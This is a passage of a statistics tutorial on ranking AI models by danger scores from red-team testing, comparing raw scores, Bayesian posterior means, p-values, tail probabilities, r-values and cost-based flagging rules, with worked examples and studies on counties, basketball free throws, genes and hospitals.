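Shrinkage also cannot correct a score that someone has picked from several runs of the same model. Senn gives the example of 200 measurements of one treatment, split into ten groups of 20, with only the highest group average reported. The ten averages share one true value, so a Bayesian analysis must account for how the reported one was picked. A red team creates the same problem when it runs ten sessions against one model and enters only the worst in a ranking, and it can fix this by pooling the sessions.

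### Ranking counts of unsafe results

Most danger scores are counts of unsafe results divided by attempts, and a beta prior suits them better than a normal one because it stays between 0 and 100%. A Beta(2, 18) prior has a mean of 2/20, or 10%, and a spread of about 6.5 points. After x unsafe results in n attempts, the posterior is Beta(2 + x, 18 + n − x), whose mean is

posterior mean = (x + 2)/(n + 20).

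The prior therefore has the same effect as 20 earlier attempts, two of them unsafe.

| Unsafe results | Danger score | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10 | 30% | 16.7% |
| 60 in 300 | 20% | 19.4% |
| 0 in 10 | 0% | 6.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The first two candidates change places. A little more testing could reverse this. If the first candidate again misbehaved in three of its next ten attempts, its total would be 6 in 20 and its posterior mean would be 20.0%.

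The last two candidates show why an evaluator should not put the observed score into the standard error formula and then apply the normal model. A candidate that misbehaved in 0 of 10 attempts would have a standard error of zero, so the normal model would not shrink its score at all, and it would rank as safer than one that misbehaved once in 1,000 attempts. Its beta posterior has a mean of 6.7% and a 95% interval from about 0.8% to 18%.

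The same shortcut distorts high scores, including A's. A's standard error would be below 15 points if its true rate were below 46%. Using a Beta(3, 12) prior, which has the same mean and spread as the normal prior in the example, averages the error over all the rates A might have. A's typical error is then about 12 points, so its estimate lies 42% of the way from the prior mean to its score, instead of 31%.

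The closest whole-number results for the four models are 5 in 11 for A, 9 in 24 for B, 44 in 136 for C and 158 in 525 for D. Under the beta prior, the posterior means are 31.1% for C, 30.8% for both A and B, and 29.8% for D. With one fewer unsafe result, C would drop to 30.5%, behind A and B. D, not A, is last here, so A's fall to last place depends on treating its standard error as known. In both versions, A's 16-point lead over D is almost entirely an effect of its small sample.

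### Fitting the prior

The usual way to estimate the prior from the scores is *marginal likelihood*, which chooses the prior that makes the whole set of scores most probable. For a beta prior with parameters a and b, the probability that a candidate drawn at random misbehaves x times in n attempts is

C(n, x) · B(x + a, n − x + b)/B(a, b),

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x attempts out of n, and B is the beta function. A computer multiplies these probabilities across all candidates and searches for the a and b that give the largest product. In the normal model, the corresponding density for a score is Normal(m, v + s²). Precise scores therefore count for more than noisy ones in the estimate of m.

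A *nonparametric* fit also maximises the likelihood but lets the prior take any shape. It can capture a small group of very dangerous models that a bell curve would miss, though it needs more data. Efron stresses that empirical Bayes in general works well only with large numbers of similar cases. A collection of attack prompts may meet this condition more easily than a list of AI models.

Some statisticians put a further prior on a and b instead of fixing their values. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) does this for AI benchmarks, where one task may have 200 questions and another 20,000. The method pulls a model's score on each task toward that model's general level.

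They illustrate it with two models tested on three tasks. The first answers half the questions correctly on every task. The second does the same on the two larger tasks but gets 115 of 200 right on the smallest. A bootstrap interval for the first model's average score minus the second's runs from −5.9 to 1.0 points, so it does not settle which is better. The Bayesian interval runs from −2.1 to −0.3, which favours the second model. But the priors they chose centre the first model on 50% and the second on 52.5%, each with the weight of about 4,000 questions. If both models had scored 50% on every task, these priors would still have put the second about 1.2 points ahead. The example shows how much a strong prior can affect the result, and an evaluator who chose one by hand would have to defend it to the developer whose model it disadvantaged.

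### How much an imperfect prior costs

An error in the estimated population mean affects noisy candidates most, because their posterior means depend on it most. If the estimate were 25% instead of 20%, A's posterior mean would rise by 3.5 points and D's by only 0.2. This five-point error would be enough to change the order to B, A, C, D, moving the two least tested models from the bottom of the list to the top.

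Such mistakes may still do little harm. Coey and Hung (2023), in *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization*, define *regret* as the total true value that a list loses compared with one chosen using the true prior, divided by the number of candidates. They prove that if the error in the estimated prior shrinks in proportion to r as the number of candidates grows, regret shrinks at least as fast as r².

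The proof bounds regret by the product of two quantities. One is the share of candidates wrongly put on or left off the list because the prior is estimated. Only candidates close to the cut-off can be misplaced, so this share is roughly proportional to r. The other is the largest error in the posterior means of those candidates, which is also roughly proportional to r. With n candidates and a prior that has a fixed number of parameters, such as a normal prior, r is 1/√n, so regret falls at least as fast as 1/n.

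Coey and Hung, who worked at Meta, tested this on experiments in which the website Upworthy showed readers different headlines and images for the same article. Standard errors varied because some experiments had more readers than others. After removing versions with too little data, they had 4,677 experiments, each comparing the click rates of two versions. They fitted a flexible prior, a mixture of normal curves with different widths, and treated it as the true distribution of effects. In each simulation, they drew effects from this distribution, added realistic errors, and used several methods to select the top 10% of experiments. They repeated each simulation 1,000 times.

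When the estimated prior came from the same flexible family, regret fell roughly as 1/n. With 1,000 experiments it could be as low as one ten-thousandth of the standard error. A nonparametric prior followed the same trend but did somewhat worse because it required estimating more from the same data. A normal prior, whose tails were too thin for these data, gave lower regret than the raw scores, but with either one, regret did not approach zero however many experiments there were.

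Identifying exactly which experiments belonged in the top 10% was harder. Even with the right family of priors, the share of mistakes fell only as 1/√n, so halving it took four times as many experiments. Coey and Hung argue that this matters little when the aim is to maximize total value, since most of the mistakes involve experiments close to the cutoff. It matters more when each mistake harms someone in particular, as when a school district dismisses the wrong teacher or a public list includes the wrong AI model.

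These simulations give empirical Bayes two advantages. The true effects came from a prior that the flexible method could represent, and they were independent of the standard errors (the assumption of prior independence). An evaluator can run a stricter test by randomly splitting each candidate's attempts into two halves. The evaluator uses the first half to make one list by raw score and another by posterior mean, then compares the two lists' average danger scores in the second half.

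### Ranking by statistical significance

Some rankings discount uncertainty even more by sorting candidates by a test statistic or its *p-value*, the probability that an average candidate would score at least this high. The usual statistic is z = (X − m)/s, the number of standard errors by which the score X exceeds the population mean m.

| Model | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| D | 5.0 | 0.0000003 |
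| C | 3.0 | 0.001 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.036 |
| A | 1.7 | 0.042 |

This is the reverse of the raw order. The p-value measures how strong the evidence is that a model is worse than average, not how much worse it is. With enough testing, even a trivial difference produces a tiny p-value. A model that scored 22% over 20,000 attempts would have a z of 6.8 and top the list, although its rate is almost certainly lower than D's.

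As testing increases, the posterior mean approaches the true rate, whereas z keeps growing for any model that is even slightly worse than average.

Ranking schools by p-value favors large schools because they have many more test results than small ones. *Ranking and Selection in Large-Scale Inference of Heteroscedastic Units* (Gang, Fu and colleagues, 2023) reports that when Sun and McLain picked the ten worst-performing schools by p-value in 2012, the largest 1% of schools were over-represented. P-values may still help an evaluator judge whether a model is worse than a fixed safety limit. They are a poor way to choose the most dangerous models, because a list sorted by p-value will mostly show which models had the most testing.

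### Lists that favour well-tested candidates

The main objection to posterior means is that they have a milder form of the same bias. In *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading*, Gelman and Price (1999) examined maps that highlight the American counties with the highest cancer rates. Small counties dominate maps of raw rates, just as lightly tested models dominate lists ranked by raw score. Statisticians had switched to posterior means to remove this effect, but Gelman and Price showed that posterior means create the opposite effect, overrepresenting large counties.

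They used the real populations of 3,082 counties but simulated the cancer rates from a prior resembling the one for deaths from kidney and ureter cancer. A county's true rate had no connection with its size, so a perfect map of the worst 10% would have highlighted counties of ordinary size. The average populations were:

| Counties | Average population |
|---|---|
| All counties | 80,000 |
| Top 10% by raw rate | 16,000 |
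| Top 10% by posterior mean | 190,000 |

Since Gelman and Price used the correct prior, a better statistical model would not have removed the bias. The bias arises because shrinkage makes the estimates for poorly measured candidates less varied than their true rates. In the normal model, true rates have a standard deviation of √v, but the posterior means of candidates with standard error s have a smaller standard deviation, v/√(v + s²). In the example's population, the standard deviation of the posterior means is 9.8 points among models tested as much as D and 5.5 points among those tested as little as A.

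Suppose again that half of the models are well tested, with D's standard error, and half are lightly tested, with A's. In each half, 6.7% of models have a true rate above 35%, but posterior means exceed 35% for 6.3% of the well-tested half and only 0.3% of the lightly tested half. About 95% of the models with posterior means above 35% are therefore well tested. A model tested as little as A would need a score of about 69% to have a posterior mean above 35%, while one tested as much as D would need less than 36%.

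Gang and colleagues found the same pattern in real data from 2005 on the gap in pass rates between richer and poorer pupils at American schools. Among the 20 schools with the highest posterior means, those with small standard errors were over-represented. The data alone cannot rule out that large schools really had wider gaps, an ambiguity that the simulated counties do not have.

A defender of posterior means can accept all this and still rank by them, arguing that the bias in the list results from using the available information well. The lightly tested half contains as many dangerous models as the other half, but the evaluator cannot tell which they are. If the task is to pick ten models to repair today, choosing those already known to be bad prevents more harm than guessing among the rest.

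That defence is weaker when readers use the list to judge where danger lies. Gelman and Price describe a survey of radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, which had few measurements from much of West Virginia. On a map of posterior means, that area looked uniformly average whether or not it was. A health department that used the map to decide where to warn residents could overlook counties with high levels, and nobody would have a reason to measure them again. An AI model with hardly any test results would likewise appear close to average and might never get the tests that could reveal a problem. Developers who know how the list works would also have a reason to limit outside testing, particularly if they expect bad results.

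One of several remedies Gelman and Price consider is to draw a possible true rate for every county from its posterior, highlight the top 10% on a map, and repeat this to produce several maps. A county with no data would be highlighted on about one map in ten, and a county with many measurements and a very high rate would be highlighted on nearly all of them. If the prior is right, a county's size has no effect on its chance of being highlighted. Gelman and Price recommend this method for exploring data but expect the conflicting maps to confuse most audiences.

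Another remedy keeps a single list and sorts it by (X − m)/√(v + s²), which compares each score with the range of scores expected at that level of testing. Lightly and heavily tested models then have the same chance of a high value. The values for the four models are 1.44 for A, 1.27 for B, 1.11 for C and 0.98 for D, which restores the order of the raw scores. The drawback is that models with the same value can differ in danger. At a value of 2, the posterior mean is about 40% for a model tested as much as D and about 31% for one tested as little as A.

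## Discounting less to match the true top list

Ranking by posterior mean gives the list with the highest expected total danger, but leaves out most of the dangerous models that have had little testing. In *Making the cut*, Henderson and Newton (2016) instead try to maximize the overlap between the reported top list and the true top list, the one that unlimited testing would produce. Their method uses the same scores, standard errors and prior as the posterior mean, but discounts uncertain scores less.

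### Maximising the overlap

Suppose the evaluator wants to report the most dangerous tenth of the population in the example. One model in ten has a true rate above 32.8%, which is 1.28 spreads above the mean of 20%. An entry on the reported list is correct if its true rate is above this bar. The chance of that is the model's tail probability, so

expected number of correct entries = sum of the tail probabilities on the list.

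The best list consists of the models with the highest tail probabilities, by the same swapping argument as for posterior means. In a large population, the reported and true lists have the same length, so each wrong entry displaces a model that belonged there. Maximising the overlap therefore minimises both wrong entries and omissions.

For the four models, the tail probabilities are:

| Model | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Probability that the true rate exceeds 32.8% |
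|---|---|---|---|
| B | 29.0% | 7.1 points | 0.29 |
| A | 28.0% | 8.3 points | 0.28 |
| C | 30.3% | 3.7 points | 0.25 |
| D | 29.6% | 2.0 points | 0.05 |

The two least tested models now lead, although they have the lowest posterior means. D's estimate is 3.2 points below the bar, but that is 1.6 of its posterior standard deviations, so its true rate is unlikely to be above the bar. A's estimate is 4.8 points below, but that is only 0.6 of its standard deviations, so its true rate is more likely than D's to be above the bar.

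The order of the top two depends on treating the standard errors as known. Under the Beta(3, 12) prior and the whole-number results used earlier, the bar for the top tenth is 33.7%, and the probability of exceeding it is 0.35 for A, 0.33 for B, 0.24 for C and 0.03 for D.

### The score each model needs

To compare ranking methods, Henderson and Newton express each one as a family of *threshold functions*, one for each list share, such as the top tenth. Each function gives the lowest score that makes the list at each standard error. When ranking by raw score, the threshold is the same at every standard error. It rises in proportion to the standard error when ranking by p-value, and with the square of the standard error when ranking by posterior mean.

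Every method must also meet a *size constraint*: if the list is for the top tenth, exactly a tenth of the population must score above the threshold. Without it, a method could capture more of the truly dangerous models by listing more models.

The best threshold function has the same tail probability at every point, because otherwise the evaluator could improve the list by swapping models. Suppose the lightly tested models just above the threshold had a tail probability of 40% and the well-tested ones just above it had 20%. The evaluator could lower the threshold slightly for lightly tested models and raise it for well-tested ones, keeping the list the same length. Each swap would add about 0.2 to the expected number of correct entries.

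In the normal model, this condition gives a formula. Let b be the bar and λ the common tail probability, and let u be the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability λ. A model exactly on the threshold then satisfies

posterior mean = b − u × posterior standard deviation.

Substituting the earlier expressions for the posterior mean and variance, and solving for the score, gives

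threshold = m + (b − m)(v + s²)/v − u · s · √((v + s²)/v).

The first two terms give the score at which the posterior mean would equal the bar. The last term lowers that score when u is positive, which happens when λ is below one half. The size constraint determines u, so the threshold also depends on how standard errors vary across the population.

Suppose that a quarter of the population has each of the four models' standard errors. For a top-tenth list, u is then 0.53 and λ is 0.30. The lowest scores that earn a place are:

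| Standard error | By raw score | By posterior mean | By tail probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points (as for D) | 36.8% | 30.5% | 32.3% |
| 4 points (as for C) | 36.8% | 31.7% | 32.6% |
| 10 points (as for B) | 36.8% | 40.2% | 38.2% |
| 15 points (as for A) | 36.8% | 52.9% | 47.4% |

A and B make the raw list, and only C makes the list by posterior mean. None of the four makes the list by tail probability, though B misses by 0.2 points.

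Henderson and Newton point out an oddity in the last column. A model with no random error would need 32.8%, the bar itself, while a model with D's small error needs only 32.3%. The threshold falls at first as the error grows, because a model that scores slightly below the bar still has a fair chance of truly being above it. This makes it harder for the most precisely measured models to enter the list, whereas ranking by posterior mean favours them.

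In this population, true rates have the same distribution at every level of testing, so a perfect list would include 10% of each group. The three methods include these shares:

| Standard error | By raw score | By posterior mean | By tail probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4.9% | 15.1% | 11.5% |
| 4 points | 5.9% | 13.8% | 12.1% |
| 10 points | 11.7% | 7.6% | 10.0% |
| 15 points | 17.5% | 3.4% | 6.4% |
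| Share of entries that are correct | 51% | 60% | 61% |

Ranking by tail probability removes much, but not all, of the bias toward well-tested models. Henderson and Newton found the same in simulations with 10 million candidates per case, where the bias of every method grew as standard errors became more unequal. Switching from raw scores to posterior means raises the share of correct entries by about nine points, and switching from posterior means to tail probabilities adds less than two. The second switch mainly changes which models the evaluator notices, because the list by tail probability has nearly twice as many of the least tested models as the list by posterior mean.

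### From tail probabilities to r-values

A tail probability needs a threshold, which depends on the length of the list. An evaluator who publishes a full ranking may not know whether readers will look at the top 1% or the top 20%. Henderson and Newton therefore combine the rankings for all list lengths into one number, the r-value. A candidate's r-value is the smallest top percentage at which its tail probability is high enough to put it on the list.

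The calculation has five steps:

1. Fit a prior to all the scores and choose a grid of list shares between 0 and 1, with more points near 0.
2. For each share, find the bar that this share of the prior exceeds.
3. Compute every candidate's tail probability at every bar.
4. For each share, find the cut-off that exactly this share of the candidates' tail probabilities reach. Smooth the cut-offs if they are jagged, and interpolate between grid points.
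5. For each candidate, find the smallest share at which its tail probability reaches the cut-off. That share is its r-value.

As the share grows, the bar falls and a candidate's tail probability rises. The r-value is the share at which the candidate's curve crosses the cut-off curve. Very small r-values are unreliable because few candidates determine the cut-off at such small shares, so Henderson and Newton set a minimum r-value of one divided by the number of candidates.

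In the population with four equal groups, the r-values are 10.2% for B, 11.1% for both C and A, and 14.8% for D. C is ahead of A by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A is ahead of C at the bar for the top tenth, but neither makes that list. A list long enough to include them has a lower bar, and at that bar C is slightly ahead.

A single ranking of this kind works only if each longer list contains every model on the shorter ones. Otherwise, an AI model could belong on the best top-5% list but not on the best top-10% list. Henderson and Newton prove that this can't happen in the normal model, where the threshold functions for different shares never cross. With other priors they sometimes cross, and then the r-value still gives an order, but that order doesn't produce the best possible list at every length.

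### How the height of the bar changes the order

For the four models, the length of the list matters more than the choice between a normal and a beta prior:

| List | Bar | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 43.3% | 0.033 | 0.022 | 0.0003 | below 0.0001 | A, B, C, D |
| Top 5% | 36.4% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.0002 | A, B, C, D |
| Top 10% | 32.8% | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.05 | B, A, C, D |
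| Top 15% | 30.4% | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.35 | C, B, A, D |
| Top 50% | 20.0% | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.997 | above 0.9999 | D, C, B, A |

The tail probabilities restore the order of the raw scores when the bar is high, but reverse it when the bar is at the population mean, as the p-values did.

In the normal model, the tail probability is Φ((posterior mean − b)/posterior standard deviation), where b is the bar. For a given posterior mean, a larger standard deviation brings the fraction closer to zero and the tail probability closer to one half. This raises the probability for candidates whose posterior mean is below the bar and lowers it for those above. Short lists have high bars that few posterior means reach, so they favour uncertain candidates.

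Ranking candidates by their probability of exceeding the wrong threshold can miss many of the true top candidates. Gu and Koenker (2021), in *Invidious Comparisons*, give an example in which 85% of true values are −1, 10% are 0.5 and 5% are 5, with standard errors spread evenly between 0.5 and 4. The task is to find the top 5% while keeping the expected share of wrong entries to 10%. Ranking by the probability of exceeding zero, a common choice in statistical testing, found 39% of the candidates whose true value was 5. Ranking by the probability of belonging to the top 5% found 69%. The zero threshold favoured candidates with modest but precise scores, which were strong evidence of a value above zero but also strong evidence against a value of 5. Ranking by p-value has the same weakness.

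An evaluator who cares about a particular rate, such as 40%, can use that rate as the bar whatever share of models exceeds it.

### Free throws, gene sets and simulations

Henderson and Newton tried r-values on basketball free throws, which resemble danger scores in that each attempt either succeeds or fails and players differ widely in their number of attempts. In the 2013–14 NBA season, 461 players took at least one free throw, and together they made 75.6% of 58,029 attempts. Thirteen players never missed, but their median number of attempts was four, compared with 82 for the whole league. The sports network ESPN handles this by ranking only players who have made at least 125 free throws. That rule excluded Ray Allen, who made 105 of 116.

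With a beta prior fitted to all the players, the rankings included:

| Player | Free throws made | Rank by raw score | Rank by posterior mean | Rank by r-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Roberts | 125 of 133 | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| Mike Harris | 26 of 27 | 14 | 15 | 5 |
| Mike Muscala | 14 of 14 | 7 | 34 | 8 |
| Dirk Nowitzki | 338 of 376 | 30 | 5 | 9 |
| Kevin Durant | 703 of 805 | 45 | 13 | 22 |

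The r-value and the posterior mean mostly agree. Where they differ, the posterior mean tends to favour players with more attempts.

The season also allowed a test of early predictions. By the end of December, Roberts had made all 18 of his attempts. He ranked 2nd by r-value and 12th by posterior mean in the mid-season table in Henderson and Newton's *Supplementary Material* (2015). He finished the season with the best percentage of anyone who met ESPN's minimum.

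One success proves little, because some players with few attempts also ranked high by r-value and then dropped. Jeremy Lamb was 13th after making 18 of 19, and Jimmer Fredette was 19th after making 9 of 9, but neither was in the top 25 by r-value at the end of the season. The posterior mean had ranked them lower, at 25th and 44th.

A broader test supports the r-value. Henderson and Newton used the full season's results to repeatedly draw a possible true ability for every player. For each list length, they counted how many of the best players by true ability were on the list made in December. On average, lists ranked by r-value included more of these players than lists ranked by raw score or posterior mean. However, the true abilities came from a beta model like the one that produced the r-values, so the test could not show how well the method works when that model is wrong.

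A second application ranked 5,719 sets of human genes, each containing 10 to 1,000 genes. A set's score was the share of its genes that laboratory screens had linked to the replication of the influenza virus. Compared with r-values, raw scores ranked small sets higher, while p-values and, to a lesser degree, posterior means ranked large sets higher. Posterior means and r-values still put the same six sets first, in the same order. Nobody knows the true order of the sets, so this example doesn't show which method is best.

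Henderson and Newton tested the methods on simulated data, where the true top list is known. They used the normal model to generate 1,000 datasets for each population size (50, 200, 1,000 and 10,000 candidates) and estimated the prior separately for each dataset. Ranking by r-value gave more overlap with the true top list than ranking by raw score or posterior mean, even with only 50 candidates. Henderson and Newton also proved that, under certain conditions, this overlap approaches the best possible value as the number of candidates grows.

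The method did worse when the prior had the wrong shape. In another set of simulations, the true values of 2,000 candidates came from Student's t distributions, which produce more extreme values than a normal distribution, but the r-values were calculated with a normal prior. The r-value list overlapped less with the true list when the tails were much heavier than normal. Other errors, such as fitting one normal curve to a mixture of several, did less harm.

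The true rates of AI models could realistically have heavy tails, since a few models may be far more dangerous than the rest. In the example's normal population, about one model in 740 has a true rate above 50%. If true rates instead followed a t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same mean and spread, about one in 145 would exceed 50%. A high score from a barely tested model would then be more likely to reflect a high true rate, and a normal prior would discount it too much.

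Henderson and Newton recommend checking how well the prior fits. Their software can fit it nonparametrically, which is the approach Gu and Koenker prefer. A prior fitted this way consists of separate values, each with its own probability, and the number of values typically grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates.

### Limiting the share of wrong entries

Even the best possible list of a fixed length can be mostly wrong. Gu and Koenker consider a case where true values are normally distributed and every candidate's standard error equals the standard deviation of those values. If an evaluator who knows the prior exactly tries to list the top tenth, about 53% of the entries don't belong there. When the variance of the true values is five times the error variance, about 30% of the entries are still wrong.

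Many of these mistakes are small. In the noisier case, half of the wrong entries have true values within about 0.53 standard deviations of the bar, and in the more precise case, half are within 0.25.

Gu and Koenker add a second limit to control wrong entries. The evaluator chooses a maximum share of candidates to list, called the capacity, and a maximum *false discovery rate*, the expected number of wrong entries divided by the expected number of entries. The best rule still ranks candidates by tail probability. The evaluator adds them from the top down and stops when the next one would break either limit. The false discovery limit is easy to check because a list's expected share of wrong entries is one minus the average tail probability of its members.

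When errors are large compared with the real differences between candidates, the false-discovery limit restricts the list before capacity does. In one of Gu and Koenker's examples, true values follow a normal distribution, and standard errors range from half its spread to its full spread. About 52% of the entries on a top-5% list would be wrong, so allowing only 20% wrong entries makes the list much shorter. In another example, 85% of true values are −1, 10% are 2 and 5% are 5, with standard errors between 0.5 and 4. The dangerous group is now well separated from the rest, and an evaluator who accepts about 37% wrong entries can fill the whole 5%. If scores are precise enough, only capacity limits the length of the list.

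In the population with four equal groups, 39% of the entries on the best top-tenth list are wrong. Limiting wrong entries to 20% would shorten the list from 10% of models to about 5.6% and raise the cut-off for the tail probability from 0.30 to about 0.50. At a cut-off of 0.50, u is zero and the threshold no longer allows for uncertainty. The list is then every model with a posterior mean above 32.8%, so ranking by posterior mean would produce the same list. With a limit below 20%, u becomes negative, and uncertain models need higher posterior means than well-tested ones.

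A strict limit on wrong entries therefore removes the advantage the overlap goal gives uncertain models. Similarly, Gu and Koenker's simulated sample has fewer disagreements between tail probabilities and posterior means once the false-discovery limit applies. How strict the limit should be depends on whether a wrong entry is worse than an omission.

### Grades instead of ranks

An evaluator may prefer to publish grades instead of a full ranking, because the data rarely support one. Grades based on percentages, such as an A for the top 5% and a B for the next 5%, make sense only if each longer list contains the shorter ones. Gu and Koenker give conditions that guarantee this when both limits apply, and show that without those conditions a longer list can omit models that are on a shorter one.

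Kline, Rose and Walters (2024), in *A Discrimination Report Card*, graded American employers on how differently they treated fictitious job applicants of different races or sexes. They chose the grades by comparing employers in pairs. For each pair, they used the prior and the data to calculate the probability that one employer discriminates more than the other. Giving the two different grades earns a reward if the order is right and a penalty if it is wrong, and giving them the same grade earns nothing.

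If the penalty is 1 and the reward is r, and the more likely order has probability p, separate grades are worthwhile when pr is greater than 1 − p, or

p > 1/(1 + r).

With a reward of 0.25, the evaluator needs to be at least 80% sure of the order. With a reward of 1, anything above 50% is enough, and ties almost disappear. The grades must also be consistent, so if X is above Y and Y is above Z, X must be above Z, even if the evidence for that pair alone is weak. A computer therefore searches for the set of grades with the best total over all pairs.

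Among A, B, C and D, the most certain comparison is that C is more dangerous than A, and its probability is only 60%. An evaluator who requires 80% to rank one model above another would give all four the same grade. One who accepts anything above 50% would rank them C, D, B, A, the same order as their posterior means.

These grades depend only on the order within each pair, so a model with a small chance of being extremely dangerous gets no extra weight for how dangerous it might be.

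### Counting how dangerous a model is

The overlap goal has a similar weakness, because a model just above the bar counts as much as one with twice the rate. Gu and Koenker describe a variant that weights each correct entry by its true value. It ranks each candidate by its tail probability multiplied by its average true value if it is above the bar. Measuring that value from the population mean gives top-tenth results of 5.1 points for both A and B, 3.8 for C and 0.7 for D. A now ties with B because A's true rate could be further above the bar.

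Gang and colleagues, whose school data showed the bias of posterior means, propose a compromise that also uses the size of the score. The evaluator sets a reference rate and a limit on the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of listed models whose true rates are not above the reference. The evaluator then chooses, from the lists that meet the limit, the one with the highest expected sum of each model's score minus the reference rate.

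Each candidate thus has a value, its score minus the reference rate, and an excess error, its probability of being a wrong entry minus the limit. The list always includes candidates with a positive value and a negative excess error, and never those with a negative value and a positive excess error. Entries with a negative excess error allow the list to include some uncertain candidates with high scores, which are chosen by their ratio of value to excess error. The method can also include an entry that scores below the reference rate but is very unlikely to be wrong, if the uncertain candidates it allows add more value than it loses.

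Suppose the reference rate is 20% and the limit is 5%. The probability of a wrong entry is 16.8% for model A, 10.2% for B, 0.3% for C and almost zero for D. C and D are below the limit, so they join first and create 9.7 percentage points of room. Adding B would use 5.2 percentage points for a value of 18, and adding A would use 11.8 for a value of 26. B fits and has the better ratio of value to room used, so it joins next. That leaves too little room for A, and the list is B, C and D.

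Measuring value by raw scores is questionable. Gang and colleagues did so partly because using the unknown true rates is technically difficult, but because of the winner's curse, their method gives models credit for some of the luck that shrinkage removes. The false-discovery limit reduces this problem only by controlling how likely a model is to exceed the reference rate, not how far its score overstates its danger.

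Gang and colleagues also use the name "r-value" for a different quantity, which measures how early a candidate joins the list as the target changes. An evaluator who publishes r-values should therefore say which kind they are.

### Ranking every candidate accurately

Some evaluators need a good order for the whole population, not only for the top. Henderson and Hartman (2025), in *Targeted Parameter Estimation for Robust Empirical Bayes Ranking*, aim to minimise the average squared error of all the candidates' percentiles. A candidate's percentile is the share of the population with a lower true rate. In the normal model, its expected value is

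expected percentile = Φ((X − m) · √(v/((v + s²)(v + 2s²)))).

The expected percentiles are 83.4% for C, 82.7% for D, 76.9% for B and 73.1% for A, again in the order of the posterior means. The expected percentile is also the average of the tail probabilities over all list shares from 0 to 100%, so it includes many low bars, which favour well-tested models, as well as the high bars that favour uncertain ones. Henderson and Newton also found that ranking by expected percentile behaves much like ranking by posterior mean.

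Henderson and Hartman's main contribution concerns the population mean m, which they replace with a prediction from each candidate's known characteristics, so that a hospital, for example, is compared with others that have similar patients. Evaluators usually fit such a prediction by maximum likelihood, which gives the most weight to precisely measured candidates. If the prediction leaves out something important, that weighting can distort the ranking of the other candidates. Henderson and Hartman instead choose the prediction that minimises an estimate of the ranking error.

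They tested this in simulations where the prediction omitted a relevant characteristic or had the wrong shape. Their method had the lowest percentile error in the main comparisons, and its advantage grew with the effect of the omitted characteristic. They also ranked 862 American schools by mathematics results after adjusting for family income, parents' education and other factors. The new method placed 68 schools at least a tenth of the ranking lower than the same percentile formula fitted by maximum likelihood did. The true order of the schools is unknown, so the evidence that the new method ranks more accurately comes from the simulations.

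If larger AI models misbehave more often, adjusting a danger list for size would identify the models that are unusually dangerous for their size. A large model with a typical misbehavior rate for its size would then rank near the middle, even if it were among the most dangerous in absolute terms. The adjusted list could help a developer find which training methods cause problems, but it would be the wrong list for deciding which models to keep from the public. Henderson and Hartman leave the ranking of unadjusted rates to future work.

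## Putting uncertain candidates first

A list used to decide which AI models to keep from the public can leave out a dangerous model or include a harmless one. Maximising the overlap with the true list of the most dangerous models treats these mistakes as equally bad. An evaluator who thinks leaving out a dangerous model is much worse has a reason to list uncertain models, because they have had too little testing to rule out that they are dangerous.

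### When a miss costs more than a false flag

Suppose that failing to flag a dangerous model costs M and flagging a harmless one costs F. If q is a model's tail probability, then

expected cost of not flagging = qM

expected cost of flagging = (1 − q)F.

Flagging is cheaper when qM exceeds (1 − q)F, which rearranges to

q > F/(F + M).

At a bar of 32.8%, which a tenth of the example's population exceeds, the tail probabilities are 29% for B, 28% for A, 25% for C and 5% for D. If M equals F, the evaluator should flag models with a tail probability above 50%, and none of the four qualifies. If M is nine times F, the threshold falls to 10%, and the evaluator should flag A, B and C.

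The ratio of M to F also determines whether the rule flags well-tested or lightly tested models at lower scores. When M equals F, a lightly tested model with A's standard error needs a score of about 62% to be flagged, while a well-tested one with D's needs 33%. When M is nine times F, the two thresholds are 27% and 31%, so the lightly tested model is flagged at a lower score.

However, changing M and F can't change the order of the models. The expected saving from a flag is q(M + F) − F, which rises with q for any M and F. An evaluator with room for only two names would choose B and A at either ratio of M to F. A higher M makes the list longer. If each of the four models' standard errors applies to a quarter of the population, the nine-to-one rule flags about 25% of all models, although only 10% are above the bar.

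Few evaluators could defend an exact figure for M or F. They could instead publish each model's break-even ratio, (1 − q)/q, and let readers decide how much worse a miss is than a false flag. Flagging A is worthwhile if a miss is more than 2.6 times as bad as a false flag. For D, a miss would have to be about 18 times as bad.

Hospital report cards raise the same problem. *Bayes rules for optimally using Bayesian hierarchical regression models in provider profiling* derived flagging rules from three kinds of cost function and applied them to 19,757 heart-attack patients at 163 hospitals in Ontario. The relative penalty for missing a bad hospital tended to affect the results more than the kind of cost function. *Statistical profiling of hospital performance using acute coronary syndrome mortality* found that models with shrinkage identified fewer unusual hospitals than models without it. An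 evaluator who shrinks scores but wants to avoid missing dangerous models therefore needs to lower the threshold for flagging them.

### When harm grows with the excess

The cost-based rule, like the overlap goal, ignores how far above the bar a model is. If harm instead grows in proportion to how far the true rate exceeds the bar, the evaluator can rank by *expected excess*, the average amount by which the true rate exceeds the bar, counting zero whenever it is below. For a normal posterior with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and with z = (b − μ)/σ for a bar b,

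expected excess = σ · (φ(z) − z · (1 − Φ(z))).

The results are 1.45 points for A, 1.31 for B, 0.56 for C and 0.04 for D. A moves ahead of B, even though A's tail probability is slightly lower.

Expected excess favours uncertain models because it ignores how far below the bar a model might be. In *Compound Selection Decisions*, Chen, Lei and colleagues (2026) study a goal that also counts shortfalls. The gain from selecting a candidate is its true value minus a threshold k, which is negative if the value is below k. The expected gain is the posterior mean minus k, so uncertainty matters only through its effect on the posterior mean.

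An evaluator can also choose a goal between these two. Suppose each point by which a missed model exceeds the bar counts w times as much as each point by which a needlessly flagged model falls short of it. Flagging B is then worthwhile when w is above 3.9. The threshold is 4.3 for A, 5.4 for C and about 77 for D.

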